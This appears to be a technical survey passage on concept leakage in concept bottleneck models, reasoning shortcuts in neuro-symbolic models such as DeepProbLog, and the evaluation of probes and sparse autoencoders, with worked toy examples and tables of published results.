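In a hypothetical set of toy animals, four kinds are equally common: plain white, plain orange, striped white and striped orange. The true concepts "striped" and "orange" are therefore independent. The "orange" unit is exactly right, while the "striped" unit reads 0 for plain toys, 0.90 for striped white ones and 0.99 for striped orange ones. For the striped toys, which are half the set, the "striped" reading also reveals the colour, so the two units share half a bit of information. The "striped" unit has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the "orange" unit has 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1), or about 0.41.

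Parisini and colleagues average the scores over concepts and over pairs of concepts. Because real readings vary continuously, they estimate the information from the distances between neighbouring data points.

They checked whether the scores predict how well a model does when every concept unit receives its true value. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own predictor when given the same concepts. A score of zero means the model's predictor uses the concepts as well as it could. Two models trained on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, show why ordinary accuracy is not enough. Both had a concept accuracy and a label accuracy of 100% after rounding, but the one trained with λ at 0.1 had an intervention score of 0, while the one with λ at 0.01 had a score of 0.674. Given all the true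 concepts, the second model was right only about a third of the time, and CTL and ICL both detected its leakage.

The table gives the correlation between each leakage score and the intervention score across models. The last column is for an older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), which is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' units.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
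|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, weakly related concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, weakly related concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
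| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL is the most useful of the three. Its correlation is statistically significant on all eight datasets, compared with five for ICL and three for OIS. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform OIS on every dataset, but their figures support this only for CTL, since OIS does slightly better than ICL on three of them. OIS also gives high values even to models that cannot leak because they pass only yes-or-no concepts to a separately trained predictor. On skin lesions, CTL's correlation is 0.49, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how models respond to corrections. That is useful for comparing designs, but too little for deciding whether a doctor can safely correct a particular model.

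*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage through accuracy instead of information. Its measure, LEAK, ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. It then compares how well the learned values and the true values predict the label as the set of concepts grows, and averages the cases in which the learned values do better. Leakage is clearest when an irrelevant concept helps the prediction. In one example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male". Unlike CTL, which examines one concept at a time, LEAK can detect information that several units carry only in combination.

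A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model predicts from its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured CTL and ICL for four designs, training each one once. A standard bottleneck scored 0.0523 on CTL and 0.0124 on ICL. An energy-based model, which learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together, scored 0.0017 and 0.0000. It appears almost free of leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

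### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to test four suspected causes of leakage. A low λ led to high leakage, as the zebra arithmetic suggests. Raising λ lowered the scores, but never to zero. When λ exceeded about 10, training favored the concepts so heavily that the models learned the task poorly or leaked more.

A second cause of leakage is a unit that can carry more information than its concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs only one bit, but a probability can carry much more, and an unbounded raw score can carry more still. Models that used raw scores had a higher minimum leakage than models that used probabilities, and their leakage fell less as λ increased.

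Missing concepts can also increase leakage. Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts from each dataset. The best accuracy obtainable using the remaining true concepts fell from 100% to 65.5% for 3dshapes and from 100% to 83.6% for birds. Models trained on the reduced set leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The last cause, a predictor that is too simple, is easy to overlook because designers often choose a linear last layer so that people can read its weights. Suppose the label is "exactly one of striped and spotted". No linear function of the true values separates animals with exactly one attribute from those with both or neither. But a linear layer can separate them if the units output intermediate values. For example, an animal with one attribute could read 1 on that unit and 0.49 on the other, an animal with both could read 0.51 on each, and an animal with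 neither could read 0 on each. All these readings fall on the correct side of 0.5. Their sums are 1.49, 1.02 and 0, so the layer can identify the animals with exactly one attribute by checking whether the sum exceeds 1.25. The layer's weights are still readable, but the units now perform part of the computation meant for the layer. In the experiments, a linear layer that could not represent the task led to more leakage in seven of nine comparisons, and high concept supervision generally did not compensate.

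### Concept embedding models

In a concept embedding model, the pair of vectors that represents each concept can carry far more additional information than a probability can, because the concept loss does not directly restrict the vectors. On the bird data, removing up to 90% of the labelled concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. Parisini and colleagues found that, across models, label accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors contained about the label and did not track concept accuracy.

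In a standard bottleneck, a higher λ reduces both kinds of leakage. In concept embedding models, it reduced leakage in the probabilities, but the vectors ended up containing more information about other concepts. This increase may not all be leakage. Parisini and colleagues could not subtract the information that the true concepts share, because estimates of information are biased for long vectors. If black wings and a black tail usually occur together, a vector that represents black wings more accurately will also contain more information about the tail, even without leakage. However, the vectors also clustered by the values of other concepts in datasets where the concepts were only weakly related.

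They also identified alignment leakage, which affects how successful corrections should be interpreted. Because training includes corrections, the network can lower its loss by putting more information about the species into the vector that a truthful correction would select than into the other one. A correction then improves the answer partly because it supplies that information. The effect appeared on the bird dataset and one of the artificial datasets, but not on the other three datasets tested. Where it occurs, higher accuracy after corrections is not good evidence that the model reasons with the concept.

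### Keeping a unit pure

The simplest fix is to round each reading to 0 or 1 before passing it to the last layer. In the zebra case, the reading is then 1 for both animals, so the hidden signal disappears and the network is right half the time. Designers have looked for less drastic methods that keep other information out of the concept units during training.

**Concept whitening.** Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, work on the arrangement of a whole layer. Let z be the layer's output for an image, μ its average and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how strongly every two units vary together. The module computes

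z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ), with W chosen so that W Σ Wᵀ = I and with QᵀQ = I.

Multiplying by W makes the units uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Q is a rotation, and because QᵀIQ = I, the outputs remain uncorrelated whichever rotation the designer picks. Concept whitening uses this freedom to point one axis at each concept. For a set of example images of each concept j, it chooses the columns q₁, q₂ and so on of Q to maximise

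Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀ W (z − μ) over the examples of concept j).

Training alternates between the ordinary label loss and this alignment. Chen, Bei and Rudin report that the module can replace a normalisation layer at any depth of the network without hurting predictive performance.

Decorrelating a layer's axes does not rule out leakage, because two uncorrelated numbers can still carry information about each other. If r is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, r and r² have a correlation of zero, yet r determines r². The alignment step raises the average reading on the "striped" axis for striped animals, but it doesn't require them all to have the same reading, so zebras and tigers can still differ along that axis. And if a layer has 512 axes and the designer names ten, the later layers still receive the other 502.

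Another conflict arises when concepts are related in the world. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.6, their axes cannot both match them exactly, because the axes must have a correlation of zero. If the error is split equally between them, each axis can reach a correlation of at most 0.95 with its own concept. ICL avoids this problem by penalising only the information that exceeds what the true concepts share.

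**Minimal concept bottleneck models.** Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual concept loss requires a unit to contain its concept but doesn't require it to exclude anything else. Their design adds that requirement. It compares the distribution of unit zⱼ given the image with a distribution that depends only on the concept label, and penalises the difference:

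total loss = L_Y + β L_C + γ Σⱼ D(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ)).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a yes-or-no concept, both distributions are bell curves with a variance of 1, and q has its centre at +3 if the concept is present and at −3 if it is absent. If the network puts the centre of p at m, the penalty for a striped animal is

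(m − 3)² / 2.

The zebra's 0.90 corresponds to a raw score of 2.20, which has a penalty of 0.32, and the tiger's 0.99 corresponds to 4.60, which has a penalty of 1.27. Both scores move towards 3, which corresponds to a reading of 0.953. The random variation in p also helps because it blurs any small gap that remains, so the last layer cannot recover the gap just by using a larger weight.

Almudévar and colleagues measured what the units still contained by withholding some factors from the concept set and training classifiers to recover them. The leakage figures below give the share of uncertainty about the withheld, task-related factors that the units removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the lowest and highest setting of γ.

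| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, weak penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
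| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

The penalty eliminated the measured leakage in the two sets of simple, controlled images but barely changed it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still hard to remove completely on such varied data. The penalty had little effect on concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds at the strongest setting.

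On Shapes3D, the accuracy figures suggest that the model trained with the weak penalty still leaks, although the leakage measure shows most of the leakage removed. The task is to name an object's shape, which is not among the concepts, and two designs that predict from yes-or-no concept values reached only 29.7% accuracy. The model with the weak penalty is right every time, so its concept units must still carry information about shape. The leakage measure missed this because it tested only for the colours of the floor and walls.

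Standard bottlenecks also retained information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, they removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 40.9% for concept embedding models and none for minimal bottlenecks. So the label loss is not the only reason that units carry extra information. The energy-based design removed 46.4%, although Skirzyński and colleagues' test had found almost no leakage in it. The two tests used different data and examined different things, and a low CTL does not show that a model has discarded the extra information.

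On birds and CIFAR-10, minimal models with weak and medium penalties generally improved the most from corrections, while standard bottlenecks sometimes got worse after many corrections. On the animal photographs, where little information leaked, all the designs responded about equally well.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) penalises leakage more directly. It adds the squared difference between I(ĉᵢ, y) and I(cᵢ, y), divided by H(y), to the loss, using a smooth estimate so that training can reduce it. Because the difference is squared, a unit that reveals too little about the label is also penalised. In preliminary tests on news articles with pictures, poorly detected concepts leaked more, and CTL and ICL tended to rise together, so the method penalises only CTL. The last layer also uses a flexible curve for each concept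 instead of a single weight, which addresses the problem of an overly simple predictor. The paper reports that its method had the best balance of accuracy, concept detection and leakage among those compared. But the concept labels are similarity scores from AI models. If those scores already contain hints about the article's category, the penalty will count them as part of the concept.

### Whether some leakage is useful

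All these remedies treat leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes that. It argues that concept sets are normally incomplete, because nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. Since users want an accurate classifier, the practical question is how to let the missing information in without spoiling the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that represents the concept and a remainder Rᵢ, under two conditions. The remainders together must supply the information about the label that the true concepts lack:

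I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

And what a concept contributes to the prediction must be located in its own part C̄ᵢ, which is the part a user changes in a correction. To encourage both, the paper proposes adding a further loss, the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Only the label predictor's behaviour under correct concepts counts here, so a network that performs badly when someone corrects its concepts is penalised heavily. The proof covers the condition on missing information and assumes that corrections leave the remainder intact. It doesn't show that the concepts also end up in their proper places. This is a hypothesis, based on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing the concept again elsewhere.

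The main experiment classified bird species, with 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed units, trained with L_int, reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a pure bottleneck. The two models' concept scores were nearly equal, and the hybrid gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid's list shared 4.31 units with the pure model's, close to the 4.45 shared between two training runs of the pure model. Without L_int, the hybrid's list shared only 2.01.

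This is strong evidence that leakage need not ruin corrections. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the two models reason alike, because many small weights can together outweigh a few large ones. If each of the 22 named units had a weight of 1 and each of the 500 unnamed units a weight of 0.2, the unnamed units would total 100 against 22, yet none of them would appear in the top five. The gain of almost 26 percentage points must come from information outside the 22 concepts.

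The zebra case supports part of the defence. "Striped" is an incomplete concept set, and without the hidden signal accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. But the leakage is not benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, because the concept and the species signal share a single number, and setting that number to 1 erases the signal. The problem would show up in L_int. With "striped" set to 1, the loss is 5.01 for a zebra and 0.01 for a tiger, an average of 2.51, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Minimising L_int could not repair the network, though, because nothing distinguishes the animals after the correction.

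The repair is to give the signal its own unnamed unit u, which is 0 for zebras and 1 for tigers, and to make the score 10 × (u − 0.5). The network is then always right, and setting "striped" to 1 no longer turns a zebra into a tiger. Both conditions for benign leakage hold. However, a user who asks why the animal is a tiger sees only that it is striped, which is also true of the zebra. Naming the new unit "orange" and training it on labels for that colour would supply the missing reason.

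Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete set of concepts, and that a partial explanation with good accuracy is better than an equally partial one with poor accuracy. This is persuasive when the user mainly wants correct answers, but less so when the user needs to know whether the concepts were enough. The user can easily see that a concept is missing when a pure model gives zebra and tiger equal probability, but not when the leaky model answers confidently.

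The claim that evidence of harm is often inconclusive is more convincing for interpretability, which has no agreed measure, than for corrections. The 3dshapes model that failed when given the true concepts is clear evidence of harm. Its concept set was complete, so it didn't need leakage to be accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing. The paper also sets aside the safety objections, including failures on unfamiliar data and reliance on misleading correlations, on the grounds that these affect neural networks in general.

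*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts extra information about the label if designers control it, but considers it always undesirable for one concept's unit to carry information about another concept. Parisini and colleagues note that a copy of a concept in another unit can keep the prediction accurate when the original unit is wrong. It would also weaken a user's correction, because fixing the original unit leaves the copy unchanged.

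The two camps give different advice about what to do when concepts are missing. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training a predictor on the true concepts. If even a flexible predictor does poorly and no further labels are available, they conclude that the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model. Their example is a system that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not record. A separate channel might let the system pick up hints of spread without disturbing corrections to the tumour grade, as Espinosa Zarlenga's approach requires. But the doctor would still see a recommendation based partly on information that isn't displayed, and could not correct that information if it were wrong.

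## Neuro-symbolic models: correct answers from wrong concepts

A leaking unit detects its own concept but also carries other information. In a neuro-symbolic model, which combines a neural network with logical rules, a unit can detect the wrong concept entirely while the model still answers correctly.

In the usual neuro-symbolic model, a neural network predicts concepts from the input, and a fixed rule written by a person computes the answer from those concepts. These models usually train on correct answers alone, without the concept labels that concept bottleneck models normally train on. Labels are expensive, and the rule seems to make them unnecessary, because predicting the wrong concepts should lead to wrong answers.

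### How a correct sum trains the digit network

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepProbLog, a programming language for building neuro-symbolic models. In their main example, a program adds two handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, without labels for the individual digits. A neural network gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9 for each image. The programmer supplies the rule that the answer is the sum of the two digits.

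If p(a) is the probability that the first image shows the digit a, and q(b) the probability that the second shows b, the program computes

P(sum = s) = Σ p(a) q(b), over all pairs of digits with a + b = s.

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 2, and the second 0.7 for 5 and 0.3 for 6. Two of these combinations add up to 8, so

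P(8) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

The loss is −ln P(8), so training lowers it by raising P(8). The derivative of P(8) with respect to p(3) is q(5), or 0.7, and with respect to p(2) it is q(6), or 0.3. DeepProbLog calculates these derivatives along with the probability and passes them to the network, where the ordinary training algorithm adjusts the weights. Because the ten values of p must add up to 1, the update raises p(3) and lowers p(2). It moves p(3) towards 0.42/0.54, or 0.78, which is the probability of a 3 given the correct sum and the network's current predictions for both images.

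The rule turns each sum into provisional digit labels, but these depend on the network's current predictions. If the network had started with 0.6 for 2 and 0.7 for 6, the same sum would have strengthened the wrong reading. Other training pairs have to correct such mistakes.

In Manhaeve and colleagues' experiment, DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher than a convolutional network trained to predict the sum directly. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because errors accumulate. The researchers concluded that the digit network could be reused for any task involving digits, which is true only if it has learned to recognise the digits.

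### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. Its network has one unit for each concept, but after training the pedestrian unit detects red lights and vice versa.

| In the street | Pedestrian unit | Red-light unit | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | off | on | stop | stop |
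| Red light only | on | off | stop | stop |
| Both | on | on | stop | stop |

The answer is right in all four cases, but each unit is right in only two. More training examples would not help, because the model already gives the right answer for every combination.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They define a shortcut as a setting of the network that fits the training answers as well as any other, but whose concepts differ from the true ones. Swapping the two units is one example, but the answers are also all correct if the red-light unit responds to both pedestrians and red lights and the pedestrian unit never responds.

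Once that has happened, the rule gives the pedestrian unit little reason to change. If r and p are the readings of the red-light and pedestrian units,

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p),

and the derivative with respect to p is 1 − r. When r is 0.99 for a pedestrian, the derivative is only 0.01. A game that Manhaeve and colleagues use as an example works the same way. The player wins if either of two coins shows heads or a ball is red. With the first coin probably heads, the derivative for the second coin is 0.05, compared with 0.4 for the first.

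The swapped units cause errors when someone reuses them for a new rule. If the rule is to sound the horn only for a pedestrian, the car sounds it at an empty crossing with a red light and stays silent when a pedestrian steps out at a green light. Marconato and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

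A formal check of the ambulance's software might not reveal the problem. An engineer could validly prove that the ambulance always stops when the pedestrian unit is on, but because that unit responds to red lights in this network, the proof would not show that the ambulance stops for pedestrians.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues found a way to count the possible shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let β(g) be the answer the rule gives for it. A map α describes what the network predicts for each true combination. The number of maps that produce only correct answers is the number of α for which

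β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

Of these maps, only the one that leaves every combination unchanged is correct, and the others are shortcuts. If the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any map, then when n combinations share an answer, the network can map each of them to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying these counts across all the answers gives the total number of maps.

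For the stopping rule, one combination of concepts means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the task is to tell whether an odd number of three yes-or-no concepts are true, four combinations lead to each answer, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps. For the sum of two digits, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps if the network reads both images together.

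These numbers show what is possible, not how often training ends in a shortcut, but they are still useful for comparing remedies. According to Marconato and colleagues, the count depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture, and a designer can try to change any of these. The table shows four remedies applied to the stopping rule.

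| Remedy | What it requires | Maps left out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Correct readings of both units whenever there is a pedestrian but no red light | 9 |
| Reconstruction | Different predicted concepts for different true combinations, so that a decoder can rebuild the image | 6 |
| Several tasks | Correct answers about the horn as well as about stopping | 4 |
| Separate processing | A pedestrian unit that depends only on pedestrians and a red-light unit that depends only on lights | 1 |

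Reconstruction does not rule out swapping the pedestrian and red-light units, because the swap loses no information. Adding the horn task rules it out and makes the pedestrian unit correct in every case. The red-light unit can still be wrong when a pedestrian is present, because the car then has to stop and sound its horn whether or not the light is red.

Processing the two digits separately leaves only the correct mapping from images to concepts, but this is hard to do with street scenes. The digits come as separate images, whereas a camera frame contains the whole scene. The pedestrians and traffic lights have to be found before the network can process them separately, and finding them is much of what the network was supposed to learn.

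### Experiments with digits

Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with the semantic loss, which penalises a network for concepts that do not fit the correct answer, and logic tensor networks, which replace "true" and "false" with degrees of truth. The training data included every combination. For each method, they collected 30 training runs with nearly perfect answers and checked the concepts.

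All runs on the three-concept task learned shortcuts. On digit addition, 97% of runs did so with DeepProbLog, 83% with the semantic loss and 100% with logic tensor networks. When the network had to process each concept separately, no runs learned shortcuts on either task. For addition, pairs of identical digits explain this result. If the network classifies each image separately and two 3s must add up to 6, it has to classify each one as 3. The digit network in the original DeepProbLog experiment also classified each image separately, so it had this protection.

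The protection fails when the training data leave out too many pairs. In another experiment, the network saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and no pair combined an even digit with an odd one. The even pairs were 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8, in either order. A network that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 gets all these sums right, and a similar exchange works for the odd digits. All ten digits can therefore be wrong while every sum is correct. (Marconato and colleagues count 49 readings that fit the sums, but their equations have only 36 solutions with digits from 0 to 9.)

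Training did produce such errors. With the semantic loss, the F1 score was 99.3 out of 100 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. The next table gives the digit scores after various remedies. Every network processed each image separately. The concept labels covered only the digits 4 and 9. The entropy term rewards a network for using all ten digits about equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
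|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

DeepProbLog did no better with these labels than without them, although in theory the labels alone should have been enough. Once a network classifies 4s correctly, the sums determine the other even digits, and the label for 9 does the same for the odd ones. DeepProbLog scored only 84.9 on the sums, so training had not reached the one perfect solution, which shows that training can miss the right concepts even when every shortcut has been ruled out in theory.

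Learning several tasks at once worked much better. The network was trained only on the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. If it learns only their sums, it can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. But under that reading, the product of 0 and 2 would be 1 instead of 0, so a network that must also learn products cannot use it. Digit scores were zero for all three methods with addition alone, between 38 and 78 with multiplication alone, and above 98 with both. The difficulty is finding a second task that separates the right concepts. For example, a rule to sound the horn for either pedestrians or red lights would not help a network tell them apart, because the stopping rule already treats them the same way.

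### Experiments with driving scenes

The digit experiments are artificial, with the 16 pairs chosen to make shortcuts possible, so Marconato and colleagues also used BDD-OIA, which has 16,000 training examples made from frames of real driving videos. The model predicts which of four actions are possible (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) from 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear. They used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the actions obey the rules. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

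| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts trained on labels alone, then combined with the rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

A low concept score may reflect concepts that are hard to see in a frame rather than a shortcut. But poor visibility can't explain all of the original errors, because adding concept labels raised the score by about 21 points. For some actions, the model without labels also predicted the same set of concepts regardless of the scene, as expected from a shortcut. The labels were themselves incomplete. Many frames lacked the annotations needed to justify a left turn, and concept predictions for that action stayed poor in every version of DeepProbLog.

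CBM-AUC is a concept bottleneck model with some additional unlabelled concepts and a learned linear layer instead of fixed rules. It had the best concept score and nearly matched DeepProbLog on actions, so the rules added little accuracy here. The rules do guarantee that DeepProbLog's actions are consistent with its concept predictions, but those predictions can still be wrong about what is on the road.

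### When training can recover the intended concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a proof that often no amount of data would fix these mistakes. If different concept predictions lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough, even infinitely many examples with correct answers do not determine the concepts. The proof assumes that the rule is correct and the training data contain no errors. So neither a correct rule nor high task accuracy guarantees that a concept unit represents the intended concept.

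There are two ways around this result. A rule can give every combination of concepts its own answer, but then the answer is a concept label in another form. The designer can also restrict the network, for example by making it process each digit separately in digit addition. According to the overview, shortcuts are harmless to someone who only wants accurate answers that obey the rule. This is reasonable as long as nobody changes the rule, reads the concepts as an explanation, or uses the model in situations that the training data no longer represent.

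Learning the rule as well as the concepts makes the problem harder. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study models in which the last layer is trainable and concept labels may be missing. They require each unit to correspond to exactly one true concept, and the last layer to combine the units correctly, including on new combinations. A unit doesn't need the right name, since a person can rename it afterwards.

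In one example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a model has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is right for all the training pairs. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is wrong. Both the concepts and the rule are simpler than the intended ones, and the researchers often observed a preference for overly simple rules in their experiments.

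They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a model can recover both the concepts and the rule, and that this depends on the number of shortcuts the task allows. But in their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet the conditions, even with several remedies combined. Debole and colleagues cite this work to argue that concept bottleneck models need good concept labels, since models trained without them can learn completely misaligned concepts.

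*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also reports that reconstruction and entropy terms fail on harder tasks. It proposes a design based on prototypes (representative examples) and shows that this greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if the network's representations form clear clusters. Even with clear clusters, the network could still swap concepts, for example by giving the pedestrian cluster the name "red light". A few labelled examples could settle which name belongs to which cluster.

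*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that checking a rule for shortcuts before training is hard in general. Showing that a rule is safe means excluding every possible shortcut, since a single one makes it unsafe. This problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for all rules. Finding the smallest repair is also hard. Excluding swaps between two concepts is not enough to show that a rule is safe, because some rules allow longer cycles, in which A takes the place of B, B of C, and C of A.

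Checking a trained network is much easier if someone can label a few examples. If the pedestrian and red-light units are swapped, one labelled frame showing a pedestrian and no red light exposes the mistake, but no number of frames with both or neither would. The labelled examples therefore need to include cases where the concepts differ but the answer stays the same.

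## Finding concepts in an ordinary trained network

Slots and concept bottlenecks both require extra design work, and bottlenecks also usually need labels and sometimes reduce accuracy. If researchers could reliably find the same concepts in any finished network, they could avoid many of these drawbacks. Their two main tools are probes and sparse autoencoders. Since October 2026, they have also argued about whether a network's own units are readable without either tool.

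### Probes: information that may go unused

Researchers use the name "probe" for a classifier like the one the bird engineer fitted to her finished network to search for red crowns. For an internal state h, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the researcher fits w and b to labelled photographs.

Take a toy network whose state has two numbers, h₁ for a red crown and h₂ for bark, and whose score for species X is 4h₂. A probe with w = (1, 0) detects red crowns perfectly, but the network ignores them. To find out whether a network uses what a probe detects, a researcher can move the state a distance δ along w and see how the score changes. If the score is u · h, it changes by

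δ (u · w).

Here u is (0, 4), so the change is zero.

Even this test can mislead. If every red-crowned bird in the photographs sits on bark, and no other bird does, a probe with w = (0.5, 0.5) is just as accurate. Moving the state along this w raises the score by 2δ, so the network seems to use red crowns, although the whole effect comes from bark. Photographs of red crowns without bark would reveal the mistake.

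### Sparse autoencoders: concepts nobody listed in advance

A probe finds only concepts that the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites a state x as a sum of a few directions dⱼ:

zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + bⱼ), x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each zⱼ is a feature, and training looks for vectors eⱼ and dⱼ that make the rebuilt state x̂ close to x while keeping most features at zero:

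loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The penalty on active features is based on the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own direction. For example, two units could represent "stripes" as (1, 0), "wheels" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "water" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is then −0.5 for both wheels and water, so it has no single meaning. An autoencoder with these three directions rebuilds the state for wheels with one feature at 1. An autoencoder with directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) also rebuilds it exactly, but needs two features, at 0.5 and 0.87. These add up to 1.37 rather than 1, so the penalty favours the directions that match the concepts.

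The features come without names, so a researcher, or more often a language model, writes a description of each one based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. The description then needs testing on other inputs.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. They built states of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the states, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore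 reconstruct states well using features that don't match the true directions.

Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. Most of the reported results come from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, whose states they rewrote with 73,728 features. One baseline had fixed random output directions dⱼ. Another had fixed random input vectors eⱼ, which determine what activates each feature. In a third, the output directions started at random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The rest of each autoencoder trained normally.

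The third baseline came close to the trained autoencoders on every test. It explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85% for the autoencoders. When one language model described a feature and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it, the predictions were right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the autoencoders. The last test checked whether editing features could change one fact without changing related ones. For example, after researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. The third baseline matched or exceeded the trained autoencoder on this test.

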